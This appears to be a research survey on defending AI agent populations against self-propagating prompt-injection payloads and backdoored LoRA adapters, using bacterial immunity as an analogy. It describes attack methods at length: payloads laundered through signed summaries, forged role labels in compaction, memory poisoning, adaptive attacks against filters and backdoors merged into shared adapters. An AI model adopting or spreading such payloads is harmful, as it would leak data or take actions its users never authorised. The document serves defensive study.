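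CRISPR also seems to reduce horizontal transfer in nature. *CRISPR-Cas systems restrict horizontal gene transfer in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Wheatley and MacLean, 2020) compared the genomes of many strains of this bacterium, which infects hospital patients. More than 80% of the strains with an active CRISPR system had spacers against mobile pieces of DNA or the machinery that transfers them. These strains also had smaller genomes, which contained fewer phages and other mobile elements. These findings are only correlations, but they fit the laboratory results.

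A phage can escape CRISPR through a mutation in the stretch that the spacer matches, but the bacteria can regain immunity by storing another piece of the same phage. Restriction-modification cannot recover in this way once a phage carries the mark.

### Infected cells that die or stop growing

If a phage gets past these defenses, many bacteria can still protect their neighbours through abortive infection, in which the infected cell dies or stops growing before the phage finishes multiplying. In *Abortive infection antiphage defense systems*, Aframian and Eldar count this as abortive infection only if the cell's own defense, rather than the phage, causes the death or dormancy.

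Experiments on *Salmonella* show that a defense can protect a bacterial population without saving the infected cells. *Prophages encode phage-defense systems with cognate self-immunity* compared bacteria with and without a working version of a protein called BstA. Phages multiplied more than a hundredfold in the bacteria without it and did not multiply in the bacteria with it, yet only 1% to 2% of infected cells survived in either group. In epidemic terms, BstA brings R down to almost zero, but measuring only the survival of infected cells would have shown no effect.

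Cells can achieve the same result in several ways. *Battling Phages* describes a system called AbiZ that makes an infected cell burst before the phages inside it are complete. In *West African–South American pandemic Vibrio cholerae encodes multiple distinct phage defence systems*, a study of cholera bacteria, unprotected cells burst within about 20 minutes of infection, while protected cells swelled and stopped growing but stayed intact for several hours. The defense worked well when phages infected only a few cells at the start. When they infected most cells at once, the whole culture stopped growing because hardly any healthy cells were left to protect.

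Koonin and Zhang describe abortive infection as a last resort and give an example of how a cell can detect that its other defenses have failed. In some bacteria, parts of a restriction-modification system keep a toxin called PrrC inactive. Certain phages carry an inhibitor that disables restriction-modification, but it also activates PrrC, which then blocks production of proteins the phage needs.

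A trait that kills its bearer can evolve because a bacterium's neighbours are usually close relatives that carry the same genes. Rousset and Sorek (2023), in *The evolutionary success of regulated cell death in bacterial immunity*, found that over 70% of sequenced bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) have defenses that involve regulated cell death.

### Counterparts in agents

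Each of these defenses roughly corresponds to a measure an operator could take to protect agents. The table also includes mutant bacteria that phages cannot attach to, because the simplest way to protect an agent is to close the route by which a payload arrives.

| Bacterial defense | What it does | Counterpart for agents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction-modification | Cuts DNA without the cell's mark | Provenance checks that reject or restrict text, skill packages and adapters without a trusted origin | The invader acquires the mark |
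| CRISPR | Cuts DNA that matches a stored fragment | Screening for learned attack patterns | The invader changes and no longer matches |
| Abortive infection | Kills or halts an infected cell | Shutdown or quarantine of an infected agent | The response comes too late, or too many are already infected |
| Altered cell surface | Prevents the phage from attaching | Closing a channel, for example by keeping outside text out of memory | The invader uses another route |

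The escape from restriction-modification has a particularly close parallel in software. Suppose a company's harness trusts any file that one of the company's own agents wrote and distrusts outside files. Alice's assistant reads an outside report that contains a payload, adopts the payload and writes a summary that repeats it. The summary carries the company's mark correctly, since Alice's assistant did write it. Bob's assistant and all the others will then trust a document that contains an outsider's instructions. As in the bacterial colony, a single failure is enough to defeat the defense, and it is most likely to happen in the most permissive assistant.

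Software can track where material came from better than bacteria can. The methyl tag shows only that the DNA has been in a cell of the right type, not where it was before. A provenance record can also list what influenced a file, so a summary of an outside report could still be treated as outside text, no matter who wrote the summary. This works only if the record survives each time an agent reads, remembers and rewrites the material.

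CRISPR has to avoid cutting its own array, because the array contains pieces of the DNA it targets. A record of past attacks on agents would also contain pieces of those attacks. If an agent kept sample payloads in its persistent memory as a warning, it would read them again in later sessions and might follow one. A separate filter can store the samples where the agent never reads them, but if the filter is itself a language model, it still has to read suspicious text without obeying it.

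The PrrC toxin suggests a useful design for shutdown. A harness could halt an agent automatically when something disables the agent's filter or alters its instruction files without permission. The agent would not have to recognise or report its own infection, which helps because the payload may already have changed its judgement. Shutdown is also less drastic for an agent than for a bacterium, because an operator can restart the agent from a clean copy, although its infected files stay in circulation.

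### Earlier computer immune systems

Computer scientists have borrowed from immunology since the 1990s, but they have mostly used vertebrates as their model. *Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) describes the biology that inspired it. The vertebrate body produces white blood cells called lymphocytes, whose receptors it generates largely at random. As some of these cells mature, the body destroys those that bind to its own proteins. The remaining cells bind mainly to foreign material, so the body can detect an invader it has never met. When a cell binds to an invader, it multiplies, and some of its descendants persist as a memory of the infection.

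Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues applied the same procedure, negative selection, to files infected by computer viruses. Their program generated random patterns and discarded any that matched the clean files. If a remaining pattern later matched part of a file, the file had changed. Somayaji (2007), in *Immunology, Diversity, and Homeostasis*, reviewed this work and found no clear advantage over an existing technique, the cryptographic checksum, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents. The code changes if anyone alters the file.

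Jeffrey Kephart of IBM developed another early design, for protecting computers on a network. It used decoy programs to catch a sample of an unknown virus, extracted a characteristic pattern from the sample and distributed the pattern to other machines. Although the vertebrate immune system inspired this design too, it resembles CRISPR in storing a fragment of the invader.

Forrest's group had more success with an idea from how the body finds viruses inside cells. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, where lymphocytes can inspect them. For a running program, the researchers chose short sequences of system calls as the equivalent. System calls are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. Their detector learned which sequences a program normally produces and raised an alarm at unfamiliar ones. Somayaji reports that it caught a wide variety of attacks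 with few false alarms. Other researchers then developed mimicry attacks, which do damage using only sequences that the detector classifies as normal. Detectors designed to resist mimicry generally caught fewer attacks or raised more false alarms.

The researchers also looked for milder responses than killing a program. Somayaji built pH, an extension to Linux that slowed down any program behaving unusually, so an attack got little computing time while normal programs carried on. Other researchers later built a system that limited how quickly a computer could make new network connections, which slows a worm's spread even if nobody has identified the worm. Hewlett-Packard included this technique in some of its routers.

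Somayaji concluded that biology had helped people describe malicious software more than stop it. One reason he gives is that a body consists of billions of disposable, self-replicating cells, whereas people don't want their programs and computers to die. In *Challenges in cybersecurity*, Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues see more promise in the comparison now that many applications run in containers, small self-sufficient units that operators can copy and destroy at will. Agents fit this description even better, provided their memory is expendable or has a clean backup.

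Bacteria are also a better model than vertebrates for some features of agent populations. Agents resemble bacteria in that each one can run separately, its clones inherit its files, and it benefits from material it gets from unrelated agents. When a vertebrate dies, all its cells die too, and what its immune system has learned is lost.

### Where the comparison fails

The wording of a payload can change far more freely than a phage's DNA. The plasmid with nine altered letters shows that a biological invader can change somewhat without losing any function. But such changes are limited, and Gurney and colleagues note that the contest between phages and CRISPR can end when the bacteria store fragments that the phages cannot successfully alter. An English sentence has an enormous number of paraphrases that would affect an agent in much the same way, and an agent may even paraphrase a payload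 unintentionally when passing it on. A filter that stores exact phrases will therefore miss many variants, so a useful filter has to recognise what a passage is meant to make the agent do.

Matching still has some value because the payloads that spread best often vary the least, such as those that travel in skill packages or contain instructions to copy them word for word. If an attacker varies the wording to avoid a filter, more copies may fail.

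Attackers also plan, whereas phages mutate without regard to the defense they face. If a filter misses one random variant in 10,000, an attacker with a copy of it can try 10,000 random variants in private, with a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes, and then release only that one. If every agent uses the same filter and it always gives the same result for the same text, the chosen variant gets past all of them. Escape rates measured with random or outdated attacks can therefore be far too low, as mimicry attacks on the system-call detectors showed.

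A phage's success depends on how many copies it leaves, but Schrom and colleagues point out that people who attack computers may want to steal data, extort money or cause a system to fail. A payload might spread very little and still reach the one agent with access to a bank account. An attacker could also exploit a defense modelled on abortive infection by sending harmless text that looks like a payload, so that healthy agents shut down. Even when a computer is infected, switching it off may disrupt traffic across a wider network, as Schrom and colleagues mention.

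Defenders can plan too, and they can distribute a new defence in a way that bacteria can't. A new spacer reaches the descendants of the cell that acquired it, while unrelated cells generally have to acquire their own. A company can analyse one failed attack and send an updated filter to all its agents the same day, including those that have never encountered the payload. But agents with identical filters also have identical gaps. Software engineers have dealt with a similar problem by randomising where each computer keeps its programs and data in memory, so they don't have to write a separate version of the software for each machine. Somayaji notes that Windows Vista and many versions of Linux adopted the technique, which defeats attacks that rely on a known layout.

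Finally, an agent can reason about what it reads. A restriction enzyme checks only for the mark, whereas a capable model can consider why a spreadsheet contains instructions to edit its memory. But attackers can exploit that reasoning with a pretext, such as the routine tidying used to justify the file-deleting payload that Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on. Even a warning, like the one Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent after finding a payload in its SOUL.md, resembles a payload because it is text from another agent asking the recipient to change its behaviour and perhaps to tell others. An agent that acts on every warning therefore gives attackers another way in.

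## Can agents check where text and code came from?

A harness could handle a warning from another agent, a summary, a skill package or a note in memory more sensibly if it had a record of who wrote it and what the writer had been reading. Cryptography can reliably establish who the writer was, but it is harder to establish what influenced the writer. Knowing the influences matters more for payloads that spread, because the agent passing one on is usually legitimate.

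### What a signature proves

A digital signature relies on two matching numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer's software computes the signature from the private key and the contents of a file. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature fits the file. The check fails if even one character has changed, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes.

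A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The file may still be unsafe, because a developer can sign malware.

If Bob's harness accepts only signed messages, an outsider cannot pose as Alice's assistant. But Alice's assistant may itself carry a payload. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) points out that an authenticated message can still contain malicious instructions. The direct messages that spread AgentWorm came from infected agents, so signatures would not have stopped them.

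A signature shows that a skill package comes from the named developer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, recommends combining signing with version pinning, in which an agent stays on a chosen version instead of always fetching the latest. If an attacker steals a developer's key and signs a hostile update, pinning keeps the update from reaching every user at once. Neither measure helps if the developer was hostile from the start. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) cites reports that up to 47% of the skills on ClawHub, a public registry, show malicious behaviour or have security issues, which can include careless work.

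*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) criticises most current harnesses for treating a signed and cleared skill as a trustworthy one. It proposes that each skill also carry a record of how far someone has verified it. A person would have to approve every irreversible action by an unverified skill, but only those actions by a verified skill that fall outside its declared capabilities. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (March 2026) still listed a signing protocol for skill registries as future work. Signed adapters have the same limits as signed skills.

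### Telling the model who wrote a message

A harness can also give the model information about a message's sender. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, proposed LLM Tagging, which puts the sending agent's name in front of its message so that the recipient can tell it from a user's request. On its own, tagging reduced the success of their self-propagating prompts by only 5%. Models often follow an injection even when the harness has labeled the text as coming from, say, an email.

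Tagging worked much better in combination with other defenses. Tagging and marking, which inserts a special symbol to distinguish agents' text from the user's, together stopped every attack. When tagging was combined with an instruction never to modify the user's request, 3% of attacks succeeded. Combined with the sandwich defense, which repeats the user's request around each agent's message, 16% did. None of these other defenses worked well alone. Marking stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after Lee and Tiwari adjusted the attacks to neutralise the symbol. They wrote their attacks by hand, tested mainly OpenAI's models, and warned that an automated search might find prompts that get past the combinations too.

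Tags are also easy to lose or forge, because they are ordinary text. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examines what happens to them when a harness summarises a long coding session. Five of the nine harnesses studied first turn the conversation into plain text, in which only a written label shows whether a passage came from the user or a tool. An attacker can put a fake label in a document, and in 87% to 100% of trials the summary then recorded the document's text as an instruction from the user. The attack never worked on the other four harnesses, which store this information in a separate field that a document cannot change.

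In live sessions with one of the five harnesses, the agent ran the attacker's command about half the time, but never in matching sessions without the forged line. Warning the summarising model about injections stopped only 13% to 25% of the forgeries. A check in the harness's code, which compared each instruction in the summary with what the user had written, caught 77% and wrongly downgraded 2% of the legitimate content. This suggests that records of origin are safer in the harness than in the text. As a simple repair, Dabirsiaghi also suggests neutralising any imitation labels before flattening the conversation.

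### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, labels every piece of data with where it came from. The harness updates the labels whenever it combines pieces and checks them before any action with consequences.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label data for integrity and confidentiality. The integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything made from both is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both.

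Nobody can say precisely which parts of the context influenced a model's output, so the harness assumes that all of them did. Once the agent has read an untrusted web page, the harness labels everything the agent writes in that session as untrusted, including summaries and paraphrases. A policy lets the agent send an email or make a payment only if trusted data alone led to the decision.

Applied strictly, this rule would block most of an assistant's useful actions after it read a single email. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

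In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, one model writes a short program from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts values such as dates and addresses. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes how an interpreter runs the program, tracks which values depend on which others and checks each tool call against the policy. Suppose the user asks the agent to send meeting minutes to an address given in some notes. An attacker who controls the notes can supply the wrong address but cannot add a step to the program, and a policy can block sending to an address that came from an untrusted file.

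On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks with planted injections, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no injection of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded in these tests. CaMeL's developers showed that an attacker could learn hidden data indirectly, for example from whether the program stopped with an error.

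FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted data, the harness stores the data and shows the planning model only a placeholder. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planning model has an isolated model read the emails and answer yes or no to whether they contain a request. The planning model is allowed to read this answer because a yes or no is too short to carry a payload. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details, and the planning model passes them to the calendar without reading them.

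The table shows the results on AgentDojo with the model GPT-4o. The percentages are tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

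The policy checks stopped the injections. Without them, FIDES still allowed 21, because nothing prevented the planning model from opening the placeholders. FIDES helped the agent complete more tasks with the checks on. Averaged over the four settings, the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent with the same checks grew from 8 points to 16. Many of the remaining failures were intended. Some banking tasks, for instance, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

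The zeros in the table depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labeled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real office doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use.

FIDES can also let a payload spread to other agents. Its policies can allow untrusted text in the body of a message, provided that trusted data determined the recipient and the decision to send. If a user asks for a summary of some emails to be posted on Slack, a hostile email can influence the isolated model, which may write the payload into the summary. FIDES then posts the summary as requested, which its policies allow, and exposes every agent that reads the channel. Those agents are protected only if the label marking the text as untrusted travels with the message. An extension of CaMeL called multi-CaMeL similarly sends trusted instructions and data from tools through separate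 channels, so the data never enters the receiving planner's instructions.

### How a signed summary launders a payload

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses "laundering" to mean that content loses the record of its origin and then seems more authoritative than that origin warrants. Signatures can make laundering worse, as the following case shows.

Agent A researches suppliers, and agent B can email a company's customers. Each has its own private key, and each harness accepts as trusted any document with a valid signature from a fellow agent. A reads a supplier's web page where an attacker has hidden instructions for agents to send the customer list to an outside address and to repeat the instructions in whatever they write. A adopts the instructions and includes them in a summary, which A's harness signs.

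B's harness checks the signature and accepts the summary as a colleague's work, because the key belongs to A and nobody has changed the text. B then sends the customer list and writes a report that repeats the passage. B's harness signs the report, so a third agent that receives it finds a valid signature from B and no trace of the web page. This happens without a leaked key or a false signature. The infected agent has put its own mark on the payload, as a bacterium does to a phage that escapes restriction-modification.

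Now suppose the harnesses also keep origin labels. A's harness labels the page untrusted when it arrives. The summary inherits the label because the page was in A's context, whether or not anyone has noticed the passage. A's signature covers both the text and the label, so B's harness can confirm that the summary is from A and that an untrusted page influenced it. B can still read the summary and answer questions about suppliers. When B tries to send the customer list, the email tool blocks the message because the outside address came from untrusted text. B's report also inherits the label, so the third agent has the same protection.

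The label does not remove the payload, so B's model still processes it and may treat it as true or repeat it. If the policy covers only emails and payments, the payload can still spread, even though it can't use those tools. To stop the spread, the harness would also have to restrict what untrusted text can cause the agent to write to memory, instruction files and shared documents, which would delay a lot of ordinary work.

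In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) tested nearly the same case within one agent's memory. In one session the agent summarised an outside vendor's document and stored the summary under the user's key. In a later session it retrieved only the summary and proposed to send an email. With signatures alone, the summary counted as trusted and the email went out. MemLineage also records what each memory entry came from, so the summary stayed labelled as outside content and the harness blocked the email.

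Signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, the one in which the attacker's key was not in the register. The other two, in which the agent's key signed the hostile content, always succeeded. MemLineage stopped all three. These tests used scripted agents, so they check the logic of the defense but not how real models behave. In a small test with live models and no defense, GPT-5.3-codex sent the email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. Neither sent it with MemLineage.

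The difficult part is deciding which earlier entries influenced a new one. In its simplest form, MemLineage treats every entry in the context as a parent of the new entry and gives the new entry the label of its least trusted parent. A hostile document in the context therefore taints even unrelated notes. To avoid that, a second model can estimate each parent's influence from 0 to 1, and the system ignores parents below a threshold.

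But a payload can lose its label if agents reword it often enough. Ouyang and Hou consider a chain in which the estimate is 0.9 for the first rewriting and falls by 30% with each further one. By the fifth it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the payload keeps its label through four rewritings and loses it at the fifth, because MemLineage treats an entry without a strong parent as trusted. An operator can reverse that default, but this causes more false alarms.

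An infected agent might also try to replace a bad label with a good one. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) describes a scheme that cryptographically ties each label to its content, so the agent can't attach a valid label from other content. The scheme creates the label when a tool first decodes hidden material that a text scanner would miss, such as an instruction concealed in the logo of an email signature.

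### Memory with authority bound to its origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) identifies three ways hostile content can enter an agent's memory with its origin hidden. The agent may rewrite the content as its own note. A trusted tool may return it, as when a company's search engine quotes a hostile page. Or the attacker may plant several items that appear to confirm one another.

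His defense sets the authority of each memory item when the agent stores it, based on the channel it arrived through and never on its content. Anything that the agent or a tool derives from untrusted content stays untrusted. If a value from untrusted memory, such as a bank account number, would determine an action, the harness requires confirmation from two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that exact action.

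Louck compared this scheme with his own versions of earlier defenses, using eight models. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Defense | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content for trustworthiness | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking what each item came from, as in MemLineage | 0% | 47% |
| Information-flow control within one session, as in CaMeL and FIDES | 84% | 68% |
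| Authority bound to origin | 0% | 0% |

The competing defenses failed partly because of how Louck set them up. His version of CaMeL and FIDES treats everything in memory as clean, so it could hardly have stopped an attack that starts there. His version of MemLineage treats an item as trusted when the link to its source is missing. The comparison is still useful because it shows how these defenses can fail when those assumptions are wrong.

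A content filter that used a language model to score memories for maliciousness stopped every laundered attack only at a setting that also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest setting that allowed every legitimate action, about a quarter of the attacks got through. Louck also ran his scheme on Mem0, a memory system that rewrites what it stores, and attack success fell from 50% to 0%. The labels survived because the harness kept them in its own record, separate from the text that Mem0 rewrote.

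An exhaustive computer check of a small model of the scheme, with three memory slots and up to two sessions, found no way for untrusted content to trigger an action without the required confirmation. That guarantee assumes correct labels and independent sources. When Louck let the attacker control two independent trusted sources, attacks succeeded 67% of the time. The scheme also lets untrusted memories bias an agent's answers, and it does not cover memory shared by several agents, where protection against horizontal transfer would matter most.

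Agents can get some protection with less effort. *Ground Truth First* (2026) tested a memory that stores what outsiders say as claims by a particular source, not as facts. In 42 trials, the agent never asserted a planted claim as true. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) scores each memory's origin and content separately and uses the lower score, so confident wording cannot make up for a doubtful source.

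### Attackers who know the defense

Most of the figures for these systems come from fixed sets of attacks, which can overstate how well a defense works. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and others of twelve defenses that work through the model or its input, such as filters, special prompts and safety training. In earlier reported tests, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defenses. In the study, attackers who adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and more than 95% of the time against the sandwich defense.

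CaMeL and FIDES belong to a different class, which Narisetty and colleagues call out-of-band defenses because they control an agent's actions from outside the model. The researchers tested one such defense, Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of permissions. A language model writes the permissions and may extend them during a task. The adaptive attack targeted that model by presenting the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step.

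Across three AgentDojo settings, attacks succeeded an average of 25.8% of the time without a defense, 4.2% with Progent, and 2.6% with Progent under the adaptive attack. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and agents needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. The agent ran on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which never obeyed an injection in one of the three settings, even without a defense. The researchers tried only one adaptive attack, and its milder wording probably also made the agent less likely to obey it. Progent also doesn't track where data came from, so the test provides little evidence about origin labels. Louck did test an attacker who knew his scheme and put fake confirmations inside hostile text. The fake confirmations failed because the scheme ignores any statements in a text about itself.

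An attacker who can't break the rules may still be able to corrupt the labels. If a user pastes a hostile document into the chat, most systems treat it as the user's own words. Narisetty and colleagues also note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

### When the agent is the source

Origin labels trace harmful content back to where it entered, so they don't help if an agent produced the content itself. In OpenAI's training, for example, models subverted themselves through their own summaries. An agent could also have a flaw from its training, a harmful adapter, or a mistaken idea. An origin check would have accepted even the ideologies that Papadopoulos and colleagues placed in a system prompt, because harnesses treat the system prompt as trusted.

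The systems described here mostly exclude cases where the harm originates in the agent itself. Ouyang and Hou assume that nobody has tampered with the model, and MemLineage treats an entry as trusted if it has no untrusted ancestors. Louck ranks an agent's own notes below a user's instructions, but the final check before an action looks only for values that came from untrusted content, so a harmful value that the agent made up would pass.

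The recipient can still protect itself by treating every other agent as an outside source. B could then read A's summaries but would need separate confirmation before acting on anything in them, even if A had never read a hostile page. This works for agents that only exchange information, but it works badly for a team with a coordinator, because the members would need confirmation for each order.

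Signatures become more useful once someone has identified a harmful agent from what it writes or does, since neither its key nor a lineage record will show that it is harmful. An operator can then revoke the agent's key so that other harnesses reject anything it signs afterward. A lineage record can also show which later entries drew on the agent's work, including entries that other agents have since rewritten and signed.

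## How can adapters carry harmful behaviour, and how can they be screened?

Origin labels don't help against a harmful adapter, because the adapter changes the model itself. Screening therefore has to happen before installation, and it has to work on a file of numbers that people can't interpret by reading.

### How an adapter works

Most shared adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers called matrices, and each layer of the model multiplies its input by several of them. LoRA leaves a matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

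W' = W + BA

In Meta's Llama-2-7B, a typical W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If the adapter's rank is 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Training changes only A and B, which together contain 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. A condenses the 4,096 values that enter the layer into 8, and B expands those 8 into 4,096 corrections to the layer's output.

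An adapter that modifies two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers has about 4.2 million parameters. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of an adapter for this model at about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model.

A person can read a skill package to look for hostile instructions, but cannot check an adapter this way, because the effect of each number in A or B depends on the rest of the adapter, on W and on the input. Ordinary use may not reveal the harm either, because an adapter can contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input includes a trigger such as a certain phrase.

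Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, put a backdoor in an adapter that classifies prompts as injections or harmless, the kind of filter an operator might install to protect agents. Adding 25 poisoned examples to a training set of 546 made the adapter classify every injection that came with the trigger as harmless, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95%. A model with 7 billion parameters was easier to compromise than the original one with 1.5 billion, as 15 poisoned examples gave a success rate of 96%.

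### Backdoors in shared and merged adapters

Users often combine adapters by adding their numbers together, which requires no training. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that contained only a backdoor and merged it in the same way with useful adapters of the kind people share on public hubs. An attacker could repeat this for many tasks without further training, and users would have a reason to download the merged adapters. A search for "LoRA" on the hub Hugging Face returned more than 36,000 results in 2025.

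On Llama-3.1-8B, the backdoors worked 55% to 96% of the time after merging with adapters for commonsense reasoning, depending on the merging method. With one of the best methods, accuracy was 85% on commonsense questions, compared with 88% for the useful adapter alone, and 63% on medical questions, compared with 65%. The programming score fell more, from 44% to 35%, so an operator who compared programming scores might have noticed the drop.

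*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested the attack separately on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The model refused 98% to 99% of a set of harmful requests before merging and 9% to 10% afterwards.

A backdoor can also survive when a user unknowingly merges an infected adapter with a clean one. In their 2024 experiments, Liu and colleagues tested a backdoor that inserted a company's name into answers. It worked 92.5% of the time when the infected maths adapter was used alone, and 80% of the time after that adapter was merged with a clean coding adapter. When the coding adapter was infected instead, merging cut the rate from 85% to 55%. Merging weakens some backdoors, but not reliably enough to serve as a defense.

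Other attacks make accidental discovery less likely by reducing false activations, where a backdoor responds to an input without the trigger. The attack in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) cut these by 50% to 70% compared with earlier attacks. Image generators are vulnerable too. An adapter in *When LoRA Betrays* produced the attacker's chosen image 99.8% of the time when the trigger was present.

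### Host range

A plasmid can replicate only in certain species of bacteria, known as its host range. An adapter is also limited in which models it can modify. Its matrices must match the base model's dimensions, and even then its corrections may not suit weights other than those it was trained with.

Liu and colleagues moved infected adapters from Llama-2 to Llama-2-chat, a version that Meta had trained further for conversation. The backdoor survived better in the maths adapter, which still improved the model's maths, than in the coding adapter, which no longer helped with coding. Its success rate fell from 92.5% to 60% in the maths adapter and from 85% to 15% in the coding adapter.

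A population of agents with different base models therefore has some protection against any one adapter, though not against text, which they can all read. The protection is weaker if many operators choose the same model. In May 2025, Liu and colleagues counted 1,909 shared adapters for Llama-2-7B alone.

### Traits that pass through training data

A trait can also pass between models without anyone sharing an adapter. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers use a prompt or extra training to give a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for tigers or a tendency to misbehave. The teacher then writes unrelated material, such as lists of numbers,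 and the researchers remove any reference to the trait. They train a student model on what remains and compare it with a second student trained on material from a model without the trait.

In the original work, the effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the trait slightly shifts which numbers the teacher writes, in a way that depends on the teacher's internal structure. Only a student with a similar structure would then learn the trait from that shift.

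*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that, in small open models, preferences can pass subliminally from teacher to student even when the two have different starting weights or were trained on different collections of text. Shared starting weights are therefore not strictly necessary, so subliminal traits may have a wider host range than adapters, although the result may not hold for much larger models.

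Subliminal learning seems too fragile to carry a trait dependably through a population. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect depends on the adapter's rank and disappears when training updates all of the student's weights. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that seven traits faded or held steady over successive generations of models, except in rare runs where a trait grew stronger and the model's writing got worse. Still, a filter that looks for harmful content in the training data would miss a subliminal trait, so an operator who trains adapters on other agents' output needs to know which models produced it.

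### Signatures and file scans

As with skill packages, a signature doesn't show that an adapter is safe. A clean scan for malicious code doesn't either. Some formats for storing weights can run a program when a computer loads the file, and a scanner can look for such programs. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found malicious files on several public hubs. But a backdoored adapter can consist entirely of numbers, with no program to find.

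A hub could also reject adapters with an unusual layout. One of the most effective merges in *LoRATK* often altered a combination of matrices that hardly any legitimate adapter uses. But when Liu and colleagues rearranged the merged adapters into a common layout, the backdoors still worked 96% of the time.

### Detectors and behavioural tests

Detectors look for backdoors either in an adapter's weights or in its behaviour. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) assembled 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained classifiers on their matrices. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler classifier based on 20 statistics from one layer of each adapter. Lelle compared similar statistics with a behavioural test, which puts various phrases before test prompts and checks whether they change the adapter's answers.

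| Method | Result under familiar conditions | Result in a harder test |
|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard (Sun and colleagues) | 98–100% accuracy | 50–95% accuracy on types of attack absent from its training |
| Twenty weight statistics (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 100% accuracy | None reported for new types of trigger |
| Single weight statistics (Lelle) | Caught all 30 backdoored adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model | Caught at most 9 of 19 for a 7-billion-parameter model |
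| Behavioural test (Lelle) | Caught all 30 | Caught 25 or 26 of 30 when no test phrase resembled the trigger |

When PEFTGuard was trained on one type of attack and tested on another, its accuracy was below 65% in all but one test. Guessing would give 50%. Sun and colleagues raised accuracy to between 90% and 95% by training on three types of attack together and combining several classifiers. A hub would therefore need a varied collection of known attacks. It would also need a new classifier for any base model with different dimensions, although 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy in one test.

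The detector built by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues scored perfectly on three families of models, with 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters in each. But the test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, and the researchers assumed that attackers would not try to evade the detector.

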